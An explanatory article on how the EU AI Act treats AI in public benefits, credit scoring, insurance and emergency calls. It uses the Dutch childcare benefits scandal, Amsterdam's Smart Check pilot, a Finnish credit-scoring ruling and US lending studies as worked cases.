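# AI in public benefits, credit, insurance and emergency calls under the EU AI Act

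## What the law lists, whom it binds and when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act grades AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a handful of practices and places few or no duties on most systems. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. Companies may sell them and organisations may use them in the EU only if the systems meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy, human oversight and more. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text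 from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the articles as amended.

One route to the label runs through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, from border control to schools. Point 5 of that annex concerns essential private and public services. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, it has four entries:

- (a) systems with which public authorities, or others acting for them, judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services (healthcare included), or grant, cut, withdraw or reclaim them;
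- (b) systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud;
- (c) systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
- (d) systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or decide who gets them first, and systems that sort patients in emergency care.

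The list is closed. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block.

Recital 58, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, gives the reason for singling out these services. As the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarises it, essential services are those that people need to take full part in society or to improve their standard of living. People who apply for public benefits typically depend on them and are in a weak position towards the authority that decides. The recital makes this point about public benefits, but it also applies fairly well to a borrower facing a bank or a caller waiting for an ambulance. Dependence on the outcome and imbalance of power are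 also among the criteria that the Commission must weigh under Article 7 before it adds a use to Annex III.

Two terms from research on algorithmic bias help to describe what can go wrong. Allocational harm occurs when a system wrongly or unfairly withholds a good such as money, credit, insurance cover or help. For example, a bank might turn down a nurse who would have repaid her loan because the system gave her a low score. A proxy is a data field that stands in for a protected trait. Where ethnic groups live in different districts of a city, a postcode carries information about ethnic origin, so a model can rank people by ethnicity even if its data has no field for it.

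### How a system comes to be high-risk

Annex III applies only to software that is an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. A model trained on past claims to flag suspicious new ones easily fits the definition.

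Much scoring software is older and simpler than that, and its status is less certain. In February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which do not bind the courts. They exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, basic data processing, and very simple predictors such as a forecast from a historical average. A benefits calculator that adds up allowances by a statutory formula therefore falls outside the definition, however much harm a wrong formula may do. The uncertainty comes from a passage on mathematical optimisation, which also excludes linear and logistic regression on the ground that they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Logistic regression, the classic technique of credit scoring, fits weights to past cases to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as default.

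The passage can be read in two ways. It could place a bank that scores applicants with a regression formula outside the Act altogether. Or the Commission may have meant only regression used as an aid to optimisation, in which case a scorecard whose weights come from thousands of past loans is still covered, because it infers in the sense of Article 3(1). The second reading fits the Act better. Parliament and the Council put credit scoring on the list when regression was already its standard tool, and it would be odd if they had meant to exclude most credit scoring. A technique's age or simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, since the annex of AI types that the European Union added for outside assessors in the Digital Omnibus includes expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. A lender can still cite the Commission's wording in support of the first reading,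 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A system's intended purpose is the use for which its provider says it is meant. Under Article 3(12), the evidence for this includes the instructions for use, the technical documentation and sales material. If a vendor's brochure recommends a general document tool for deciding housing-benefit claims, the tool has a listed purpose, even if the contract's small print says otherwise. The provider must settle this before the system reaches the market. The European Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, so dividing the work among several modules would not avoid the listing. It would treat AI agents that act in linked steps the same way.

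A listed purpose normally makes the system high-risk, but Article 6(3) contains an exemption that the Commission calls the filter. It is open to a system with one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications;
- improving the result of finished human work, for instance the wording of a letter;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decision, with proper human review before anything changes;
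- preparing for an assessment, say by indexing and searching files.

In all four conditions, the system does not materially influence the decision. In the Commission's examples, a tool that refers a benefits official to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines is preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in the case is not. Filing documents under "identity" or "travel" meets a condition, while labelling them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label is already a judgement. In its draft guidelines, the Commission rejects any separate test of whether a system poses a significant risk once one of the four conditions holds, but it also wants the conditions read narrowly, in light of the system's influence on the decision. These two positions can point to different answers for a borderline tool.

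The filter is never available to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. All AI systems process data automatically, so a provider only has to check whether its system uses personal data to judge or predict something about someone. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but a credit score plainly is, and so is an insurer's estimate of one applicant's health risk. The filter will therefore rarely apply in credit and insurance. It can apply more often in benefits offices and emergency centres, where some software only files, routes or transcribes.

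According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label by promising that a human will take the final decision. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. For example, a program that rates benefit claims still rates them when an official signs the letter. For classification, the reviewer's role matters only as possible evidence that the program's own task is merely procedural or preparatory. The structure of the Act supports this reading, since Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight removed the label, any provider that met this one requirement would be free of all the others.

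### Provider and deployer

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a benefits office, bank, insurer or emergency centre, uses the system in its work. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own loans is both provider and deployer. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when they produce output for use inside it.

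Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An office that uses a general-purpose chatbot to judge claims therefore takes on the full duties of a provider. The chatbot's original maker must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. General-purpose vendors have good reason to include such a statement in their terms, and the office would then have to document, without the maker's help, a system whose inner workings it may not know.

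The main duties in the amended text from Osborne Clarke fall as follows.

| Duty | Articles | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | 9 | Provider |
| Use suitable data and examine them for bias | 10 | Provider |
| Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years | 11, 18 | Provider |
| Build in automatic logs; keep them for at least six months | 12, 19, 26 | Provider builds; both keep the logs they control |
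| Supply clear instructions for use | 13 | Provider |
| Make human oversight possible; assign competent people to it | 14, 26 | Provider; deployer |
| Reach suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Provider |
| Run a quality management system | 17 | Provider |
| Assess conformity, declare it and affix the CE mark | 43, 47, 48 | Provider |
| Register in the EU database | 49 | Provider; deployers that are public authorities |
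| Follow the instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents | 26 | Deployer |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them | 26 | Deployer |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | 27 | Public bodies, private bodies providing public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems |
| Explain individual decisions on request | 86 | Deployer |

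Several of these duties exist so that somebody can check the provider's work afterwards. The provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it current, so that an authority can judge whether the system meets the requirements. Small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form. The provider must also have a quality management system for its organisation, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and a record of which managers are responsible for what. For banks and other financial institutions under EU rules on internal governance, compliance with those rules counts as quality management under the Act, except for risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which they must still arrange under the Act.

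For the uses in point 5, the provider then assesses the system's conformity itself, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require an independent assessor, as the European Union's new list of assessor categories confirms. But if patient-triage software also falls under the EU's medical device rules, the provider follows the assessment procedure in those rules, which may involve an outside body.

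Finally, the provider enters the system in an EU database. A provider that relies on the filter must also register, and must document why the system qualifies and why it does no profiling. The Omnibus shortened the entry for these providers, removing items that included the short summary of their grounds. Outsiders can therefore see which exemption a provider has invoked but not its reasoning. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

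Providers make the initial judgement in both the filter and the conformity check, but national market surveillance authorities can re-examine a system's classification, order corrections and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. For smaller firms the limit is the lower of the two figures, a concession that the Omnibus extended to small mid-caps. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, may provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures, and decide whether and how far their own public authorities can be fined.

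### When the rules begin

The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the start for everything in Annex III by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The European Union's legislators explain in recital 40 that the technical standards and guidance providers were to rely on were late, that many national authorities were not yet in place, and that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs disproportionately.

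Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Suppose a company puts a credit-scoring system on the market in November 2027 and a private lender begins to use it. Without such a change, the system is still exempt in 2030. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so the lender is also free of its own high-risk duties for that system, though not of data protection law or the Act's prohibitions. Under recital 39, once one unit is lawfully on the market, the company may keep selling the same type and model to other lenders under the exemption as long as the design stays unchanged.

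Suppose a benefits office starts using an eligibility system in that same November. A significant change to its design would make the rules apply here as well. Even without one, the provider and deployer must both comply by 2 August 2030, because the system is intended for a public authority. If the office had introduced a new system in January 2028, the rules would have applied from the first day.

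One objection to this rule is that it rewards haste. A private vendor that launches on 1 December 2027 may escape the requirements indefinitely, while a competitor that launches a similar product a day later must meet them all, and the postponement gave vendors sixteen more months to launch before the deadline. The rule may also discourage improvement, since a redesign that would make an old system fairer could bring it under the Act. In the rule's defence, EU legislators rarely make firms rebuild products that were lawful when sold, and scoring models age, so few designs will stay unchanged for long. The strength of this defence depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders routinely refit their models to fresh data, and neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 settles whether a refit with the same variables and method is a change of design. If it is not, a scoring system from 2027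 could stay outside the rules for a very long time.

Some of the support that the delay was meant to allow time for is still missing. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems are high-risk. It published a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December, so the readings of the filter and of human review given above could still change.

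Technical standards are further behind. A harmonised standard is a specification from the European standards bodies with a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, were still in development.

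## Public benefits and the Dutch childcare scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents a childcare benefit that covers most of the cost of nurseries and childminders for families on low incomes. The tax administration pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income and childcare hours, and settles the amount after the year ends, so corrections are routine. Yet until 2019 the administration treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over small or imaginary faults, and demanded sums that many of them could not repay. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), and the government resigned a month later. The scandal has since become a standard argument for regulating AI in public benefits, although an algorithm was only one part of it.

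### How the model scored parents

In 2013, Dutch politicians demanded tougher checks after news reports that a Bulgarian ring had claimed benefits for people who did not live in the Netherlands. That year, the tax administration began using what it called a risk classification model. According to Amnesty International's October 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, developers had trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand.

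One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and according to Amnesty, applicants without it received a higher score. Dutch journalists reported in November 2021 that a low income also raised the score. The reviewing official could see that an application had scored high, but not whether the cause was, for example, an unusual number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality. Amnesty also found that the administration could suspend payments while it investigated a flag, so a family could lose money before anyone had established a fault.

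The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the use of nationality and reported in July 2020 that scoring applicants by nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depends on lawful residence, so officials had a reason to check the status of some applicants, but the authority found that this did not justify the scoring. It also found two practices outside the model unlawful and discriminatory. The administration had kept the second nationalities of some 1.4 million Dutch citizens on file after it should have deleted them, and its staff had used nationality in searches for organised fraud. In one such search, officials followed up a lead about some Ghanaian claimants by requesting data on every applicant with Ghanaian nationality.

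In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for these three violations. In April 2022 it added a fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list held the names of about 270,000 people, many of whom never learned they were on it.

### From a flag to a debt

A recovery rule determined the size of the debts. Parents had to show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. If they could not, the administration held that they were not entitled to any benefit for that year.

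A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €12,000 and receives a benefit of 90%, or €10,800. The parents' own share is €1,200, but they can prove only €900, leaving a gap of €300, because they paid one bill late or lost a receipt. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the administration reclaims the full €10,800, 36 times the gap. Under a proportional rule, the parents would keep 90% of the €11,700 in costs they can prove, or €10,530, and would owe €270. A missing signature on a childcare contract could have the same effect as the missing receipt. The administration also refused an ordinary payment plan to parents whom officials labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence.

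The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it adopted a milder reading without any change to the statute, so that reading had been available all along. The 2020 committee blamed the administrative courts for this, along with ministers, officials and parliament. In February 2024, a second parliamentary committee extended the criticism to fraud policy in general in its report *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to People and the Law). It concluded that all three branches of the state had failed and that the same thing could happen again.

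About 70,000 parents had applied for redress by 2025, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000 and has debts cancelled, and there are further payments for larger losses and for the children. The whole operation is expected to cost well over €7 billion.

### The model's share of the harm

Nobody has published a count of the parents whose troubles began with a high score from the model, but there are good reasons to think that many began in other ways. The redress scheme covers benefit years from 2005, eight years before the model existed. The best-documented victims are some 300 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A team of officials selected them because it suspected the agency of organising fraud, and stopped their benefits as a group in 2014. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that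 the administration had checked parents of foreign origin more often than others, but the finding covers the administration's methods as a whole and doesn't isolate the model's effect.

The evidence establishes that the model used nationality unlawfully, and that a high score exposed families to a recovery rule that could ruin them. An accurate and unbiased model would have spared some of these families an investigation, but others with a real €300 gap would still have faced the same €10,800 demand. The recovery rule explains the size of the debts much better than the model does, while the model and the other uses of nationality help explain who faced them.

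### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam has supplied some evidence on whether better design would have removed the bias. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to check more closely for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and published the findings in June 2025. The city had given the journalists access to the model and its test results.

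The designers had tried to avoid the tax administration's mistakes. They chose an explainable model, so a reviewer could see how much each input added to the score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit history, and left out nationality, gender, age and postcode. But the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, because the remaining inputs carried some of the same information. The team then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, until the gap between the groups nearly closed.

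In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also sent more people to investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding problems. The city had promised fewer and better-targeted investigations, and it ended the project in November 2023.

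The pilot shows that a correction which works on historical data can fail on new applicants, and that only measurement in live use will reveal the failure. But one small pilot can't show that fair scoring is impossible. Only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants were flagged, so the comparison between groups rests on few cases and some of the reversal may be chance.

The officials who built Smart Check had a serious argument for trying it. Caseworkers also select people, on hunches that no one records, whereas a city can test a model on thousands of cases and adjust it. The Eindhoven case supports this argument, since officials chose those families without any score. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, opposed the project from the start because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all. Random checks would avoid both hunches and scores,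 but would lead to more investigations of people who have done nothing wrong. The pilot's results did not justify using Smart Check instead of caseworkers' judgment, but the city could compare the two only because it had measured how the model performed.

### What point 5(a) covers

Both models would fall under point 5(a), the entry on essential public benefits and services, if an authority introduced them today. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts family benefits, housing benefits, minimum income and childcare among these. It treats a system that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a caseworker then decides whether there was fraud, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Unlike the entry on credit scoring, point 5(a) has no exemption for detecting financial fraud. Neither model could use the filter, because both profile applicants.

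Point 5(a) also covers systems that set priorities, such as those that rank applicants for social housing or allocate scarce hours of home care, but not tools that only name the office or person who should handle a file. The boundary depends on how the routing affects the applicant. The European Commission includes a tool that decides whether a healthcare application needs in-depth examination by an outside body. A tax office therefore could not avoid point 5(a) by describing its fraud score as a way of distributing files.

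Point 5(a) does not cover tax remission, on the ground that it is not a benefit or service as such, even if it gives people financial support. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the form of the aid. The Dutch childcare benefit is covered, although a tax administration pays it. If another country helped the same parents by remitting part of their tax, a model that flagged them for fraud could fall outside point 5(a), even though the consequences for a wrongly flagged family would be much the same.

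The AI Act also does not cover the parts of fraud work that people do themselves. An official who searches a database for everyone with Ghanaian nationality uses no AI system, and neither does an office that keeps a blacklist by hand. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has called for a broad reading of the definition of AI because simple systems can discriminate too, but even a broad reading would not include a list of names.

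### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess in writing, before they first use a high-risk system, how it may affect people's rights. The Commission's original proposal had no such duty. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) reports that the European Parliament secured it in the negotiations, as a partial remedy for a law mainly about product safety.

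The duty applies to public bodies, and to private bodies that provide public services, such as a housing association or a private clinic with a public task, for nearly every use in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer of a system for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so private banks and insurers must carry out the assessment too. A lender, for example, would have to consider which groups of applicants its scoring might exclude and how a refused borrower can complain.

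In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the assessment must set out:

- the deployer's process in which the system will be used;
- how long and how often the deployer intends to use it;
- the kinds of people and groups that it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of the provider's information;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint procedures.

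In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It must update the content if it considers that something has changed. After the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment before use begins, or the deployer to abandon a system whose risks turn out to be grave.

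The template is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026) announced it on 16 November 2026, invited comments until 15 January 2027 and called on deployers to test it on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version once it is published, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

Many deployers must already assess the risks of their data processing under the GDPR. The original Article 27 said that the new fundamental rights assessment should complement that one. Since the Omnibus, a deployer may include or refer to parts of the data protection assessment that already meet an obligation. This avoids duplicate work, but the new assessment may then neglect rights other than data protection. Mantelero wrote a further, unofficial guide for applicants for EU research money, *Fundamental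 Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026). As Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the guide warns that data protection assessments pay little attention to other rights in practice. The guide advises rating the risk to each right separately, from low to very high, without averaging, so that good data security could not offset a high risk of discrimination.

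Consultation is optional. Under *Recital 96* of the AI Act, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. Amsterdam went further by consulting its Participation Council on Smart Check, but the city overrode the council's objections until the pilot failed.

### Registration, notice and access for rights bodies

The Act lets the public see part of the fundamental rights assessment for a benefits system. Public authorities, and those who act for them, must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database before they begin. Their entry links to the provider's entry and includes summaries of the fundamental rights assessment and, where there is one, the data protection assessment. The provider's entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic. If the provider has not registered the system,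 the authority may not use it. Entries for benefits systems are public, unlike those for police and border control.

Private banks and insurers that deploy AI have no such duty. They send their assessments to the market surveillance authority, and the public sees no summary. For regulated financial institutions, that authority is normally their financial supervisor.

Under Article 26(11), public and private deployers must also tell people, without being asked, that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 26(11) doesn't require them to disclose the score or the reasons for it. A person who knows that a system was involved can then ask for an explanation under Article 86 or complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85.

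Individuals will rarely be able to prove discrimination from their own file, because it shows only in a comparison of many files. Article 77 therefore gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to the documents that the Act requires. Under the Omnibus, these bodies now request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must hand them over and, where necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, the rights body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. This route may take longer, but a small equality body no longer has to get the documents from a reluctant ministry itself. Rights bodies keep their other powers under national law.

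### The duties applied to the Dutch model

If the tax administration had introduced its model under these rules, it would have been both provider and deployer, because it built the model for its own use. It would have had to examine its training data for bias, document the model's accuracy for different groups, and describe the model's inputs in a public register. The register entry would have needed only a concise description, so the administration might have written "personal and income data" without mentioning nationality. The technical documentation would have had to be more specific, and the data protection authority could have obtained it through Article 77. In reality, the authority reported on the nationality input seven years after the model came into use.

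Parents would also have known that a scoring system was used in their case. Many spent years unable to find out why the administration had singled them out, and a notice would have given their lawyers a starting point.

It is harder to judge whether the impact assessment would have helped. A conscientious official who filled in the six items would have listed foreign parents and poor parents among those affected, then would have had to ask what happens to a family after a wrong flag, and so would have found the recovery rule. But the administration would have been assessing itself, and it had a poor record of heeding unwelcome advice. In March 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the administration had wronged the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. Its managers did not follow her advice. The impact assessment would at least have gone to an outside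 authority.

Using nationality in the score was already unlawful under data protection law, so for this part of the scandal the new duties would mainly have exposed an existing violation sooner. They would not have applied to the blacklist, the manual searches by nationality or the team that pursued the Eindhoven agency. They also could not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which came from the administration's reading of a benefits statute and which the highest administrative court supported. A model that met every requirement of the Act could still have referred a parent with a €300 gap to an official who then demanded the whole €10,800. Until October 2019, the courts considered such demands lawful.

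## Credit scoring and discrimination between borrowers

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He had no missed payments on record, and the company had not asked about his income. As AlgorithmWatch recounts in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the refusal came from a scoring system that used his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The system gave fewer points to members of groups in which bad credit records were more common, based on population data. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

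Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided the case on 21 March 2018. It accepted that lenders operate for profit and may check creditworthiness. But it held that the check must consider the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not decide solely on a model of how other people behave. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) sets out the tribunal's reasoning on each trait. The tribunal found that scoring by first language separated applicants along ethnic lines without a compelling reason. The company had not shown that data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay. EU law already ruled out sex as a risk factor in this context. The tribunal accepted only that age might be relevant when a lender assesses young applicants.

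The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. Discrimination is direct when someone fares worse because of the protected trait itself, and indirect when a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Svea Ekonomi had six months to change its practice or pay a €100,000 fine, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), a presentation from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The company objected that no outside body should set its lending criteria and that the ruling affected the whole industry, but it did not appeal. It was probably right about the industry, since Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who had brought the case, said in a statement that Equinet published that other lenders used similar scoring without looking at the individual's finances.

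### How a credit score works

Most credit scores use more detailed data than Svea Ekonomi's. A developer collects records of thousands of past loans, including what the lender knew about each borrower at the time, such as income, debts and missed payments, and marks the loans that ended in default. A statistical model fitted to these records estimates a new applicant's probability of default, which the lender usually converts into points.

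The lender also needs a cut-off. Suppose a small loan earns the lender €60 if the borrower repays and costs it €540 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender breaks even on average when 60(1 − *p*) = 540*p*, which gives *p* = 10%. It therefore accepts applicants whose probability of default is below 10% and refuses those above.

Any credit scoring model assesses an applicant partly on how other people behaved, so the tribunal's distinction between individual and group assessment is less clear than its wording suggests. A missed payment is the applicant's own conduct, but its weight in the score comes from data on other borrowers who missed payments. Svea Ekonomi's system stood out because it used almost no information about an applicant's own conduct if he had no defaults on file.

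The records also show only whether the people a lender accepted repaid, not whether those it refused would have. If loan officers once turned away reliable applicants from some group, the records contain few members of that group who repaid, so a model fitted to those records has little evidence for correcting the mistake.

### Thin files

Removing protected traits from a model does not make it equally accurate for everyone. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for the loan described above. Each group contains 800 safe applicants, who have a 5% chance of default, and 200 risky ones, who have a 35% chance. So 110 people in each group would default and 890 would repay.

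Everyone in group A has a long credit file, so the model can distinguish safe applicants from risky ones. The lender accepts the 800 safe applicants and refuses the 200 risky ones, of whom 130 would have repaid. In group B, half the applicants have thin files, perhaps because they are recent immigrants or have always paid in cash. These 500 people have the same mix of safe and risky applicants as everyone else, but the model cannot distinguish between them and gives them all the average risk of 11%. That is just above the cut-off, so the lender refuses all 500, along with the 100 risky applicants who have long files.

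| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 890 | 890 |
| Applicants accepted | 800 | 400 |
| Good payers refused | 130 | 510 |
| Share of good payers refused | 15% | 57% |

The model uses no protected trait, and its estimate for the thin files is correct on average, so comparing predicted and actual default rates would reveal no fault. Sargeant and Magnusson propose a subtler test, conditional estimation parity. Among applicants with the same legitimate features, the average gap between estimated and true risk should not depend on the protected group. The lender in the example would pass this test too, because its model overestimates the risk of 400 safe applicants by 6 percentage points and underestimates that of 100 risky ones by 24, so the errors cancel out.

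A lender that knows each applicant's group can see that it accepts half as many people from group B as from group A, but the gap could reflect a real difference in risk. Its records do not show how many refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received loans. To find out, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of them.

The lender loses money as well. A safe applicant brings in €30 on average, so refusing 400 of them costs €12,000. If data on rent payments or bank transactions could separate the safe applicants from the risky ones, the lender would gain by buying it at any price below €24 per thin file. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), a study of the US mortgage market, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predicted default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because of sparse files rather than badly fitted models. They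 estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in approval rates.

### Evidence from lenders

Supporters of algorithmic lending argue that it can widen access in this way. They also argue, as Amsterdam's officials did for Smart Check, that a model is easier to test and correct for bias than a person's hunches. The best-known tests of these claims are American, partly because US law requires most mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and ethnicity. Europe has no comparable law, and its researchers can seldom link loans to ethnic origin.

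Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, examined who would gain if mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. They fitted both kinds of model to US mortgage data and compared their predicted default risks. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change.

A flexible model may widen the gaps between groups in two ways. It may reconstruct race from combinations of other fields, which the team calls triangulation, or it may fit the permitted fields better. For example, a simple regression might assume that risk rises smoothly as income falls, while a flexible model can capture a steep rise below a certain income, which disadvantages any group with many members below that level. The team attributes the wider gaps mainly to this better fit, so finding and removing proxies for race would have eliminated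 only a small part of the effect.

Fuster and colleagues also simulated a market in which lenders act on these predictions. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they report that decisions on whether to lend shifted in favour of disadvantaged groups, but the effects on borrowers' interest rates were strongly unequal. More people from every group would probably get a loan, but the team finds that average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These are simulations, and real lenders may not pass on changes in predicted risk so directly.

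Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied the interest rates that mortgage borrowers paid. They used a feature of the US market to separate discrimination from differences in credit risk. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, take over the default risk on many mortgages for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers fall in the same fee band, credit risk gives the lender no reason to charge one more than the other.

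Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and on federally insured loans, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. On the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the gap was about as wide at online lenders that used algorithms as at other lenders. On federally insured loans, it was narrower at the online lenders, but only for loans from 2009 to 2015 and refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

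People often cite an earlier draft of this study for the claim that algorithms discriminate 40% less than face-to-face lenders. In that draft, Bartlett and colleagues put the extra cost at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home purchases and 3.6 for refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points come to about $237 a year. The published version supports the weaker claim that lenders with algorithms discriminated less on some loans and no less on others.

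### What point 5(b) covers

Point 5(b) covers creditworthiness, which the European Commission's draft guidelines define as a person's ability and willingness to pay. Under the guidelines, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A credit agency's system is high-risk even if the agency only sells the scores and a bank, landlord or phone company makes the decision. Svea Ekonomi's system would probably be on the list of high-risk uses if it counts as AI. It is unclear whether a points table built from population statistics, like Svea Ekonomi's, or a regression scorecard does.

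The Commission would leave out several neighbouring uses:

- tools mainly for detecting fraud, such as forged payslips, even if their output later feeds into a credit assessment;
- models that only calculate how much capital a bank must hold against its loans;
- systems for margin credit, which investors take out against their securities, and for other credit that the Commission considers non-essential, such as travel loans and premium credit cards;
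- tools that only set prices.

If a fraud-detection tool marks an applicant's genuine payslip as forged, the applicant can lose a loan just as someone with a low score can. Because of the fraud exemption, however, the tool's provider has no duty under the Act to test whether it makes this mistake more often with foreign documents. The exemption for non-essential credit is narrow. It is based only on a recital about essential services, not on the wording of point 5(b), and a provider must show that its system is solely for non-essential credit, so a model for consumer loans in general remains on the Act's high-risk list.

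The capital exemption is hard to apply because EU banking rules require banks to also use their internal risk ratings in lending decisions. If a bank uses one system for both capital calculations and lending decisions, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. If a separate scoring system takes the capital model's rating as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk.

The exclusion of pricing matters most in light of the American evidence, since both studies found inequality in interest rates, but it would not affect the two findings equally. The gap in the simulations by Fuster and colleagues comes from predicted default. A system that predicts default evaluates creditworthiness, so it is high-risk even if the bank uses the prediction to set a rate. The Commission also treats systems that combine assessment and pricing as high-risk.

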